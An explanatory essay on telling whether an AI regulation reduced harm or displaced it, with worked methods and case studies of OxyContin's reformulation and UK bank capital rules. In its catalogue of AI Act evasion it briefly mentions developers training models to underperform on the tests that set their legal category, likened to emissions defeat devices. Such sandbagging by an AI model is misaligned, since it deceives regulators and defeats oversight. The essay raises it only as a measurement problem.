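# Telling whether an AI regulation prevented harm or displaced it

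## What displaced harm is and how to put a number on it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce harms such as biased hiring decisions, fraud, fake sexual images and the misuse of very capable models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. A fall in harm among the systems a law like this covers does not by itself show that the law works. Fewer people may be suffering the harm, or just as many may be suffering it through a company, tool or practice that the law does not reach. Criminologists, who have long asked the same question about police crackdowns, call the second outcome displacement. They call the opposite, a fall in harm in places the rule does not cover, a diffusion of benefits.

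Some writers on AI governance expect risk-based rules to displace harm. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that harm moves from regulated to unregulated domains, from visible to opaque actors and from centralised to decentralised infrastructure, so it appears to shrink where the regulator is looking. In Paz's example, a regulator requires bias audits and human oversight for AI used in hiring and lending. Firms respond by splitting one high-risk system into a filter, a recommender and a nominal human reviewer, each of which falls below the legal threshold, and the discrimination continues even though every audit is passed.

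Paz made up this believable story to show a mechanism, and does not count harm before or after any actual rule. Paz writes that the pattern has been "repeatedly observed" but does not name a case.

Companies use a related argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for giving up AI rules for the sake of speed, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" (moving business to wherever the rules are lightest) will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. This differs from Paz's claim, which is about where people get hurt, because a lab could move abroad without changing the harm at home, and harm could move to another country without any company relocating.

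The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A measure that only displaces harm is an especially difficult case because it will usually look as though it works.

### Direct effect, net effect and displaced share

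The direct effect of a rule is the change in harm that it causes inside its own reach. The net effect is the direct effect plus the changes it causes everywhere else. The places, providers, products or forms to which harm moves are its destinations, and the displaced share relates the two sides:

displaced share = rise in harm at the destinations ÷ fall in harm where the rule applies

A displaced share of 0 means that none of the harm moved, and a share of 1 means that all of it did. A share above 1 means that the rule increased total harm. A negative share means that harm also fell in the places it was expected to move to, which is called a diffusion of benefits. The net fall in harm equals the direct fall multiplied by (1 − displaced share).

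These calculations should include only changes that the rule caused. If fraud rises in a neighboring area because a new scam has arrived there, that rise is not displacement, even if it coincides with the rule. Evaluators can count displaced harm only where they look for it, so their estimates of the displaced share tend to be too low.

### Where harm can go

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the most systematic catalogue of ways to escape AI regulation. It covers "avoision" of the AI Act, meaning conduct that keeps to the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and includes only moves that make economic sense for the firm. Firms have a motive for avoision because compliance is estimated to cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while openly breaking the law risks fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

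Yew and colleagues sort the moves by legal effect: escaping the Act's scope, qualifying for one of its exemptions, or falling into a more lightly regulated category. Sorting them by where an evaluator would have to look is more useful for measuring displacement.

One form of displacement is geographic. A provider could run its models outside the EU and pass their output to a person who is also outside it and who makes a decision that affects someone inside. The firm can argue that what reaches the EU is a human judgement. The drafters of the Act foresaw something like this and wrote a recital against it, but Yew and colleagues think the argument remains open. The computing moves but the victim does not, so an evaluator who counts harm by server location will record a success even though no one in the EU has benefited.

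Harm, or responsibility for it, can also pass to another actor. The Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" who places a system on the market and fewer on the "deployer" who uses it. A provider therefore has reason to define the system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for anything else takes over the provider's duties.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model to show how badly this can go. The creator of a general-purpose AI model brings its safety to some level, an application developer then raises it further, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Each one's cost is a constant times the square of the improvement it makes.

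If the cost constants in their equations are 1 and revenue is 4 per unit of safety, split evenly, then without a rule the creator raises safety by 1, the developer adds another 1, and the product ends at 2. If a rule requires only the developer to reach 1.9, the creator can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the developer is legally obliged to do all the work. The developer spends 3.61 to earn 3.8, which is barely worthwhile, and stops at the minimum. Safety falls from 2 to 1.9, and the creator's profit rises from 3 to 3.8.

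The sketch holds the split fixed, but Laufer and colleagues let the players bargain over it and find that the effect persists across a wide range of settings. Well-chosen minimums for both players remove the effect and can leave both better off. In this model, the rule shifts safety work. Harm rises inside the regulated product, so strictly speaking the increase is a direct effect of the rule, not displaced harm.

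Firms can also displace harm by switching to a different product or method. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below that threshold and performs nearly as well. Firms can also wrap an AI system in conventional rule-based software and claim that the combined product no longer counts as AI. Yew and colleagues describe a precedent from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them similar plants outside the legal definition.

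Regulation can also postpone harm. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a firm could develop a product under that exemption and commercialise it later, once the firm can afford to comply. A study that stops after the first year would count the postponed harm as prevented.

In the last route, harm takes a form that nobody records. Developers could train a model to underperform on the tests that decide its legal category, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut emissions during inspection. They could also spread training over many machines so that no one can add up the computation. Recorded harm would then fall without any drop in actual harm. This problem depends on the reporting rate, the share of real incidents that end up in a given record.

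Yew and colleagues say they found little documentation of firms doing these things in response to the AI Act, and they rely on precedents from other fields. No court had yet interpreted the Act when they wrote. An evaluator can therefore use the catalogue to decide where to look for harm, but not to estimate how much there is.

### Estimating what would have happened

Every quantity defined so far depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. The simplest substitute is the level of harm before the rule, but it fails whenever harm was already rising or falling. Suppose complaints about an AI product were about to double because twice as many people had started using it. A rule that keeps complaints level has halved them relative to what would have happened without it, but a before-and-after comparison shows no effect.

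Difference-in-differences uses an unregulated group to estimate how harm would have changed without the rule. The evaluator measures harm in both groups before and after the rule, then subtracts the unregulated group's change from the regulated group's. If harm fell from 200 to 150 in the regulated group and rose from 80 to 90 in the unregulated group, the estimate is −50 − 10 = −60. The groups can start at different levels, but they must be groups that would have changed by the same amount without the rule, a condition economists call parallel trends. Evaluators usually check whether the trends were parallel before the rule. If they were, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The method also requires that the rule not affect the unregulated group, which is false if harm is displaced into that group.

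Synthetic control is for cases where one place has adopted a rule and no other single place resembles it closely. A computer weights a pool of unregulated places so that their combined harm follows the regulated place's as closely as possible in the years before the rule. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the mix might be 60% one state and 40% another. After the rule begins, the mix serves as the counterfactual, and the gap between it and the real place is the estimated effect. To judge whether a gap is unusual, evaluators run placebo tests, which repeat the exercise on places that had no rule.

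### Three states

In an invented example, one state regulates an AI service. Without the rule, harm would have stayed at 100 cases a year everywhere. With it, 20 of the cases that the rule pushes out reappear in the state next door.

| State | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Neighbour | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Distant | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Neighbours tend to be alike, so an evaluator would naturally compare the two and get −30 − 20 = −50. The true effect is −30 directly and −10 net, so the estimate is five times the net effect. The displaced share is 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds.

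Comparing the regulated state with the distant one gives −30. That is the correct direct effect, but it is three times the net reduction because it leaves out the 20 cases that moved to the neighbour. To count them, the evaluator has to treat the neighbour as affected by the rule, compare it with the distant state as well (+20), and add the two results, which gives −10.

Counting cases also gives every case equal weight. If each displaced case does 1.5 times the damage of the case it replaced, perhaps because the unregulated service has no safeguards, then 20 displaced cases do as much damage as 30 of the original ones and the gain is zero. The gain disappears when the displaced share multiplied by the relative severity reaches 1. If the displaced cases are milder, a simple count understates the gain.

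Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proved the general result behind the example. A spillover is an effect of the rule on units that it does not cover. If trends would have been parallel without the rule, and nobody reacted before it began, then:

difference-in-differences estimate = effect on regulated units − average spillover onto comparison units

With the numbers above, that is −30 − 20 = −50. When the spillover runs opposite to the effect, as with displacement, the estimate comes out too large, and when it runs the same way, as with a diffusion of benefits, too small. A displaced case counts in the rule's favour twice, first by leaving the regulated state and again by raising the level against which the evaluator judges that state. (Butts calls the effect on regulated units the "total effect" and reserves "direct effect" for units with no regulated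 neighbours. When only one state regulates, the two are the same, and neither includes the harm that turned up elsewhere.)

Because the formula uses an average, adding unaffected states to the comparison shrinks the bias. If the evaluator compares the regulated state with 49 others, only one of which received the 20 displaced cases, the average is about 0.4 cases per state and the estimate is −30.4. This almost removes the bias, but it also hides the displacement, so a reader who takes −30.4 for the whole effect will still overstate the net gain threefold. Synthetic control can increase the bias, since it gives more weight to the states most like the regulated one, and those are often where the harm would go. If the neighbour gets three quarters of the weight and the distant state the rest, the estimate is −45.

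Butts corrects for spillovers by assuming they stop beyond some distance and estimating the trend only from comparison units farther away. Grouping the nearer units into rings then gives an estimate of the spillover at each distance. But distant units may follow different trends, which would replace the spillover bias with another bias.

A dispute over American Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods, shows how the choice of comparison areas can affect the result. According to Butts, one team compared the zones with qualified areas whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another team compared them with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the zones also reduced poverty in the nearby comparison areas.

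Butts's framework also allows for distance along a supply chain or through a network, which suits AI better than geographic distance. But it needs some units that the rule cannot affect, and finding one may be the hardest part of applying the framework to an online service that anyone can open from anywhere.

Random assignment does not remove the difficulty. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Vazquez-Bare, 2019) re-examines a trial in Bogotá that gave randomly chosen pupils cash if they stayed in school. In 1,594 of the households, more than one child had registered. Parents might have shifted attention and money from a sibling to the child with the grant, and a comparison of the two children would then have counted the sibling's loss as part of the programme's benefit.

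### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a compact measure for the same problem. Bowers and Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient in 2003, and Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, sets out the formula. It uses a target area A, where the measure applies, a zone B into which crime might move, and a control area C. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

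WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The numerator measures the change in harm in the surrounding zone, and the denominator measures the change in the target area, both relative to the control. For the three states, the numerator is 120/100 − 100/100 = 0.2 and the denominator is 70/100 − 100/100 = −0.3, so the quotient is about −0.67. Values between 0 and −1 mean that some harm moved, but less than the rule removed. Values below −1 mean that harm rose more in the surrounding zone than it fell in the target area, and positive values mean a diffusion of benefits. In this example, the quotient is the displaced share with its sign reversed.

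Dividing by the control area keeps a common trend from distorting the measure, which matters when use of a technology is growing. Suppose harm would have risen by a quarter everywhere without the regulation. The after counts become 87.5 in the regulated state, 150 next door and 125 in the control area. Going by raw changes, 12.5 cases would seem to have left the regulated state and 50 to have arrived next door, a displaced share of 4. The quotient is still −0.67.

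The quotient can miss displacement when harm reaches the control area. Suppose the 20 displaced cases split equally, with 10 going to the neighbour and 10 to the distant state that serves as the control. B1/C1 is then 110/110, so the numerator and the quotient are both zero, although two thirds of the harm has moved. The quotient also misleads when the rule has failed. If harm rose in both the target and the zone around it, the numerator and denominator are both positive, so the quotient is positive, just as it is when there is a diffusion of benefits.

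Cahill used the measure on five public housing sites undergoing redevelopment in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., drawing one ring around each site out to 1,000 feet and a second from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The Washington sites showed a fairly consistent diffusion of benefits, while the Milwaukee results were mixed, with displacement in some comparisons. Cahill insists that these results are descriptive. The quotient has no test of whether chance could have produced it.

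A related measure, the weighted displacement difference, does come with one. The ArcGIS *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference*, documentation for a mapping program, describes a statistic that compares the target area and its displacement zone with a similar control area and a zone around that. The same comparison can be made for the three states by adding a fourth that also stays at 100. If each count varies by chance as independent random events do, with a variance equal to its average, the net change of −10 has a standard error of about 28, so it is far too small to distinguish from zero. With the same percentage changes, the direct effect would become statistically significant at the usual 5% level at about 160 cases per state, but the net effect only at about 3,000. An evaluation can easily be large enough to show that a rule reduced harm where it applies and far too small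 to show whether total harm fell.

### What police researchers found when they looked

Policing has the longest record of measuring displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for instance by securing cash machines. They concluded that displacement is the exception after such measures, though many people regard it as inevitable. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that displacement appeared in 26% of the review's more than 570 separate checks and a diffusion of benefits in 27%.

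| Kind of movement | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These percentages count reviewers' judgments, so they don't mean that a quarter of the crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded for each check whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. There is less evidence on the size of displacement. In 13 studies that allowed a calculation, spatial displacement, where it occurred, was on average smaller than the gain. Older reviews had similar findings. In 1993, Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies.

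Nearly half of the checks in the table were for movement to another place, which was among the types of displacement found less often. Movement to another time was found at the highest rate, in 11 of 31 checks, but that sample is small.

According to the Center, the figures are low because offenders know certain streets, targets and techniques, and moving to a new area means more effort and risk. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will not cross town to steal. Addicts, career criminals and anyone with an easy alternative nearby are more likely to carry on elsewhere.

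This record is evidence against treating displacement as the default outcome of a rule, as Paz roughly does. It is less clear how far the record applies to AI. Street offenders who move have to learn a new neighbourhood, but people refused by one chatbot or image generator can try another within a minute, so the effort of switching may deter them much less. The Center also warns that its figures may be too low, because offenders can move to jurisdictions that supply no data, or to offences such as internet fraud that are hard to detect. For an AI harm, those are the shifts most worth checking.

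## OxyContin's reformulation and the move to heroin

Many Americans who misused the painkiller OxyContin in 2010 were addicted and had an easy alternative nearby. Police researchers expect displacement most under these conditions.

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid like morphine and heroin. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a pill that released a large dose slowly over twelve hours. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once, which gave a more intense high and raised the risk of addiction and death. On 5 August 2010, without public notice, Purdue stopped shipping this pill. Four days later it began shipping only a version that turned gummy when crushed.

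No law required Purdue to develop the new pill, though the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, approved it. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, an analysis of industry documents, links Purdue's decision to competition and to company officials' concern that the regulator was becoming more cautious.

The switch still serves as a test of supply restriction, because it did what a ban on crushable OxyContin would have done. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) explains why it is in one respect a cleaner test than most laws. When a government restricts a product, it is hard to separate the reactions of other suppliers, who may step in, from those of consumers, who may switch to something else. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin and withdrew the old pill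 everywhere at once, so no other supplier could replace it and only consumers could react.

Between 2010 and 2014, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing alone is weak evidence that the reformulation caused either change. States were also setting up databases to monitor opioid prescriptions, Florida was closing its "pill mills" (clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot), and heroin had been getting cheaper for decades.

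### Comparing states by earlier misuse

The new pill reached every state at the same time, as a national AI rule might, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common misuse of the old pill had been. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

They took each state's misuse rate from a national household survey, which asked whether people had used OxyContin in the past year without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. Averaged over 2004 to 2009, the rate ran from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. They then checked that the new pill had made more difference where misuse was higher. In the quarter of states with the highest rates, misuse fell by nearly half, while in the lowest quarter it rose slightly. Finally, they estimated this equation:

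deaths per 100,000 in a state and year = a fixed level for the state + a fixed level for the year + (the state's misuse rate before 2010 × a coefficient for the year) + chance variation

The state's level accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year's level accounts for nationwide changes, such as a fall in the price of heroin. The coefficient is the extra deaths, relative to 2009, associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse. It measures the effect of the new pill only if trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states would otherwise have been parallel.

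For heroin, the coefficients were close to zero in every year before the reformulation and rose from 2011. To get a single figure, Alpert and colleagues also fitted a straight trend that could jump and change slope in 2011, then combined the two to estimate the effect in 2013. This table gives the results for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, with controls for population, education, unemployment and state drug policies.

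| Deaths per 100,000 involving | Change by 2013 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heroin | +2.5 | 1.1 |
| All opioids except heroin | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Natural opioids, such as oxycodone | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| Synthetic opioids, such as fentanyl | +0.6 | 0.3 |
| Any drug | +1.3 | 2.8 |

Rhode Island's misuse rate was 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, so the equation predicts about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 there. The national average before the change was about 1 per 100,000.

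Only the heroin estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the displaced share is hard to calculate. Dividing the rise in heroin deaths by the fall in natural-opioid deaths gives a share of about 1, but dividing it by the fall in deaths from all opioids except heroin gives about 6. Leaving out deaths involving more than one type of opioid gives estimates of +1.8 for heroin and −2.7 for natural opioids, a share of about 0.7.

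The net effect is also uncertain. Alpert and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that switching to heroin "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new pill. For a state with average misuse, their 95% range for the change in all overdose deaths runs from about 2.4 fewer to 3.9 more per 100,000, against a starting level of 13.

The heroin result holds up in most of their checks. When they controlled for each state's general painkiller misuse, the OxyContin estimate rose to 3.6 and the estimate for general misuse was slightly negative. This is evidence against the databases or other broad opioid policies being the cause, since their effects should have followed general misuse. The estimate was still 2.2 after they excluded Florida, along with Kentucky and West Virginia, whose residents bought from Florida's pill mills. Heroin prices did not fall faster in high-misuse states,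 and cocaine deaths, used as a placebo test, showed little relation to earlier OxyContin misuse.

The result is more sensitive to how misuse is measured. With the 2008–09 survey alone, the heroin estimate halves to 1.3, partly because one survey wave is noisy. Unusually high state readings in those years may also have fallen back anyway. The same problem affects the easily quoted figure of 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse removed. That figure is based on misuse falling by 0.8 points for each point of earlier misuse, as measured from 2008–09. Measured from the earlier waves, the fall was only 0.4 points, which would double the number of extra deaths per point removed.

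Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the new pill explains as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. They set every state's earlier misuse rate to zero and found that heroin deaths would have grown by 21% instead of 101%. But no state had a rate below 0.26%, so the calculation extrapolates beyond the data. It also attributes to other causes any increase in heroin deaths that the new pill caused equally in every state, because the year fixed effects absorb it.

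### One heroin death for each opioid death avoided

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when each trend changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then chose the month with the clearest break. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from their trend in August 2010, and heroin deaths in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks had a significant downward break in the same quarter.

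They then sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received before the reformulation and by how many heroin deaths they had, a proxy for how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both were high. In those states, growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not slow. It slowed in the other three groups, and the difference between states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin and those with plenty of both is statistically significant (p = 0.014). The share of harm displaced therefore seems to depend on how easily people can get a substitute.

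Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationwide, a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, a displaced share of 1. They base this on finding no significant break in the trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths, so a somewhat smaller share would also fit the data.

Deaths could stay level even if most people who gave up pills did not move to heroin, because heroin is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15% for recreational users of pain pills and 0.5% for heroin users. At those rates, if three in ten of the people who stopped misusing pills took up heroin, the added heroin deaths would equal the pill deaths prevented. The true break-even share is probably higher, since people who crushed OxyContin were presumably at more risk than the average pill user. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing opioids probably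 fell, so an evaluator would have reported a success by counting users but not by counting deaths.

### Seven years later

Between 2009 and 2017, the fatal overdose rate rose by 27 per 100,000 people in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) used nearly the same design as the 2018 study they co-wrote to estimate how much of that gap resulted from the reformulation.

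The main change was the spread of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, through the illegal supply from 2013. Powell and Pacula found that by 2017, a state whose earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation (0.23 points) higher had 4.5 more deaths per 100,000 involving synthetic opioids, 1.3 more involving cocaine, and 4.7 more overdose deaths in total. (The first two figures overlap because one death can involve several drugs.) Nationally, they estimate that the new pill raised the overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013, or 14%, and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling it.

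They attribute this to the growth of the illegal market. Former pill users increased the demand for heroin, and dealers stretched their supply with cheap fentanyl. Fentanyl then got into cocaine, either through dealers or through users who combined the two. Cocaine deaths that did not involve a synthetic opioid were only weakly related to earlier OxyContin misuse, which fits this explanation. Some of the people who died may never have misused a painkiller.

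The 2018 study used cocaine deaths as a placebo test, on the assumption that a change to a painkiller should not affect them much. Four years later, cocaine deaths were counted among the outcomes to which the harm had shifted. Such a placebo test works only if the harm cannot shift to the outcome the evaluator chose.

There was also a small diffusion of benefits. Deaths involving stimulants such as methamphetamine but no synthetic opioid fell in high-misuse states relative to the others. Powell and Pacula suggest that people were more likely to combine stimulants with prescription opioids than with heroin.

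Growing markets in high-misuse states may also have supplied neighbouring states, raising deaths in the low-misuse states used for comparison. Under Butts's formula, the true harm would then be larger than the estimate.

### Whether the pill brought the fentanyl

The move to heroin had other possible causes too. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, on the overdose epidemic, cites a fall in the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram of heroin from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research that dates the move from pills to heroin before 2010. Both help to explain why heroin was a convenient substitute. Neither easily explains why deaths began to rise in September 2010, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been high.

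Fentanyl is harder to account for. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* reports that from 2008 to 2022, overdose deaths rose with the share of police drug seizures that contained fentanyl, even after adjusting for fixed differences between states and for national trends. An evaluator should adjust for fentanyl's arrival if it reached some states first for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, but if demand from former pill users drew it in, adjusting for it would remove part of the reformulation's effect.

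Powell and Pacula have some evidence that demand drew in synthetic opioids. Before 2010, deaths from these drugs followed similar trends in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Deaths later rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher, but the rise was not linked to earlier misuse of painkillers in general. A state's OxyContin misuse rate also tends to be lower when its neighbours' rates are higher, so a drug spreading across a region would not easily produce this pattern.

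Evans and colleagues describe heroin as mostly white powder east of the Mississippi and mostly black tar in the west. Dealers can mix fentanyl into powder more easily, but Powell and Pacula's extra controls cover only population, race, age and share of foreign-born residents, not the type of heroin. Their calculation also implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 without the new pill, a result they concede may come from extrapolating too far. The direction of their 2017 finding is more believable than its size.

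### The people who never started

In the American Economic Association's *The heroin balloon* (2018), Alpert argued that the new, hard-to-crush pill may have pushed existing users to heroin while reducing the number of future users, so most of its benefit might come later.

Powell and Pacula looked for signs that fewer people were becoming addicted. If so, the link between earlier misuse and overdose deaths should have weakened over time, and first-time admissions for opioid treatment should have fallen in high-misuse states. Instead, the link grew stronger and first-time admissions rose.

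The admissions test is weak, because someone who had misused pills for years and sought help only after moving to heroin would count as a first admission. A benefit of this kind would also take years to show up in deaths. Evans and colleagues cite research that heroin users who die do so on average five to ten years after they start, so few of the people whom the new pill kept from starting in 2011 would otherwise have died by 2017. But they don't expect a large benefit even in the long run, when they roughly estimate that the new pill might prevent 120 deaths a year.

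### What a two-year evaluation would have found

An evaluator who counted only OxyContin misuse through the end of 2012 would have called the new pill a success. One who also counted deaths from heroin and other opioids would have judged it roughly neutral. Evans and colleagues end their main state comparisons in 2012 to avoid the fentanyl years, and they find that combined deaths slowed in three of the four groups of states. The slowdown shrank when they added 2013 and 2014. Powell and Pacula estimate that the change had done serious net harm by 2017.

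A longer study gives other causes more time to affect the outcome. The estimates to 2013 leave out most of the fentanyl deaths. The estimates to 2017 include more of them but are open to more rival explanations. An evaluator who publishes only the shorter-term estimates should call the result provisional, particularly when the restriction has sent customers to an illegal market that can change what it sells.

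### What the design needs

This method needs places that depended on the restricted product to different degrees, and a record of that dependence from before the restriction. The household survey had asked about OxyContin by name since 2004. A survey that began in 2010 would have been too late, and one that asked only about painkillers in general would have identified the wrong states as most dependent on OxyContin. When Powell and Pacula replaced the survey data with the amount of OxyContin shipped to each state, which includes use by patients as well as misuse, the estimated effect on heroin deaths in 2017 was no longer statistically significant.

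The method also needs a count of every harmful substitute, including unexpected ones. Death certificates record heroin, fentanyl and cocaine separately, but 20 to 25% of those for drug poisoning do not specify a drug. Total overdose deaths include these cases and don't require the evaluator to predict which drugs people will switch to, though they still miss harms such as hepatitis C, which can spread when people move to illegal drugs. The broad count is also noisier. Using data to 2013, Alpert and colleagues could not tell from it whether the new pill had increased or reduced deaths.

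## Lending rules and the lenders they do not cover

Opioid researchers had no sales figures from heroin dealers, so they inferred the move to heroin mainly from death records. Lending is better documented, because Britain's central bank collects loan figures both from banks subject to British capital rules and from branches of foreign banks that are not. Three economists used those figures to estimate how much lending moved to the branches when regulators tightened the rules.

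Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Most countries applied 8% to every bank, but British regulators set a separate minimum for each one and revised it from time to time. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) covers the years 1998 to 2007, when these minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%.

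The minimums applied to 104 banks, 48 British-owned and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to 173 UK branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company under British supervision, while a branch is part of its foreign parent and is supervised by its parent's home regulator, which typically required 8%. When Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) raised one bank's minimum, a branch could lend to that bank's customers without facing the increase.

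### How much the regulated banks cut

Capital costs banks more than borrowed money, so a bank with a higher minimum may lend less instead of raising more capital. Aiyar and colleagues compared changes in each bank's minimum, 132 in all, with the quarterly growth of its lending to nonfinancial companies. They used employment in the 14 sectors the banks lent to as a control for demand. When the FSA raised a bank's minimum by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over four quarters.

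The estimate would be misleading if the FSA had tightened the rules for banks whose loans were already going bad, since those banks would have lent less anyway. Official reviews after the financial crisis found that supervisors had paid more attention to a bank's organisation and systems than to its finances. Changes in loan write-offs did not predict changes in the minimums. Controlling for past write-offs left the estimate almost unchanged, and controlling for future ones reduced it from 7.6 points to 5.7.

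The estimate would be inflated if other regulated banks had taken over the customers, but Aiyar and colleagues found no significant sign of this. They concede, though, that a bank might cut lending more when its minimum rises alone than when every competitor's rises too.

### A reference group for each branch

Aiyar and colleagues then worked out which branches competed with the banks that had cut back. For each branch, they built a reference group of regulated competitors, weighted by the sectors the branch lent to.

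Suppose a branch makes 75% of its loans to manufacturers and 25% to hotels. One regulated bank supplies 40% of all regulated lending to manufacturers and none to hotels, and the FSA raises that bank's minimum by one point. The average increase is then 0.4 points behind manufacturing loans and zero behind hotel loans, so the increase for the branch's reference group is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 points. For a branch that lends only to hotels, the increase is zero, and that branch serves as a comparison. In the opioid studies, states differed in their exposure to the new pill in much the same way.

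Aiyar and colleagues also used the sector weights to calculate how fast the reference group's lending was growing. That growth can be related to the branch's for reasons other than the minimums. When hotels do well, every lender lends them more, and a branch that wins customers through better service reduces its competitors' lending. So they used only the part of the change in regulated lending that changes in the minimums could explain, a method known as instrumental variables. It works if the FSA's decisions affected branches only through what the regulated banks did.

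In six versions of the calculation, each using 2,088 to 2,472 quarterly observations of branches, a 1% reduction in the reference group's lending raised a branch's lending by 2.7% to 3.3%, with an average of 3.0%.

### From 3% to a third

A 3% rise in lending at the branches does not fully offset a 1% fall at the regulated banks, because the branches were much smaller. The average branch lent £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank.

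share of the cut offset = 3.0 × (630 ÷ 9,500) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The regulated banks lent about £988 billion in total and the branches about £109 billion. A 1% cut in the regulated banks' lending therefore removed £9.9 billion, of which the branches replaced £3.3 billion. The displaced share was about a third, measured in lending rather than harm.

The evidence that some lending moved is much stronger than the evidence that a third of it did. The lowest and highest of the six coefficients give shares of 0.30 and 0.36, but that range doesn't account for chance variation. If the reported p-values test the summed coefficients, the 95% range runs from about 0.14 to 0.56 in the simplest version and from 0.03 to 0.69 in the one with the most controls.

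The result held after controls for bank regulation, economic growth and inflation in each branch's home country. A harder problem is that the average British minimum tended to rise when the economy was growing, and branches might have lent more then even if no regulated bank had cut back. The controls for sector employment and national growth should remove most of this effect, but only if they capture demand well.

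Aiyar and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, because borrowers could also have turned to lenders abroad or to the bond market. They left out household lending, mostly mortgages, because banks were moving many of those loans off their books.

The estimate was possible only because there was a list of the unregulated competitors, and every branch reported its lending by sector just as the regulated banks did. Without those reports, an evaluator would have seen only the cut in lending at the regulated banks. AI firms outside a rule's thresholds may not file comparable reports.

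### Which branches took the loans

Foreign banks often had both a branch and a subsidiary in Britain. Such a bank could respond to a higher minimum capital requirement by moving loans from its subsidiary to its branch. In a follow-up, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) separated these transfers from competition between lenders by comparing 21 branches that had sister subsidiaries with 96 that had none.

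| Branches that lent more | Whose minimum had risen | Share of the cut offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those without a UK sister | Competitors | 22.1% |
| Those with a UK sister | The sister subsidiary | 12.9% |
| Those with a UK sister | Competitors | 8.1% |
| Total | | 43.1% |

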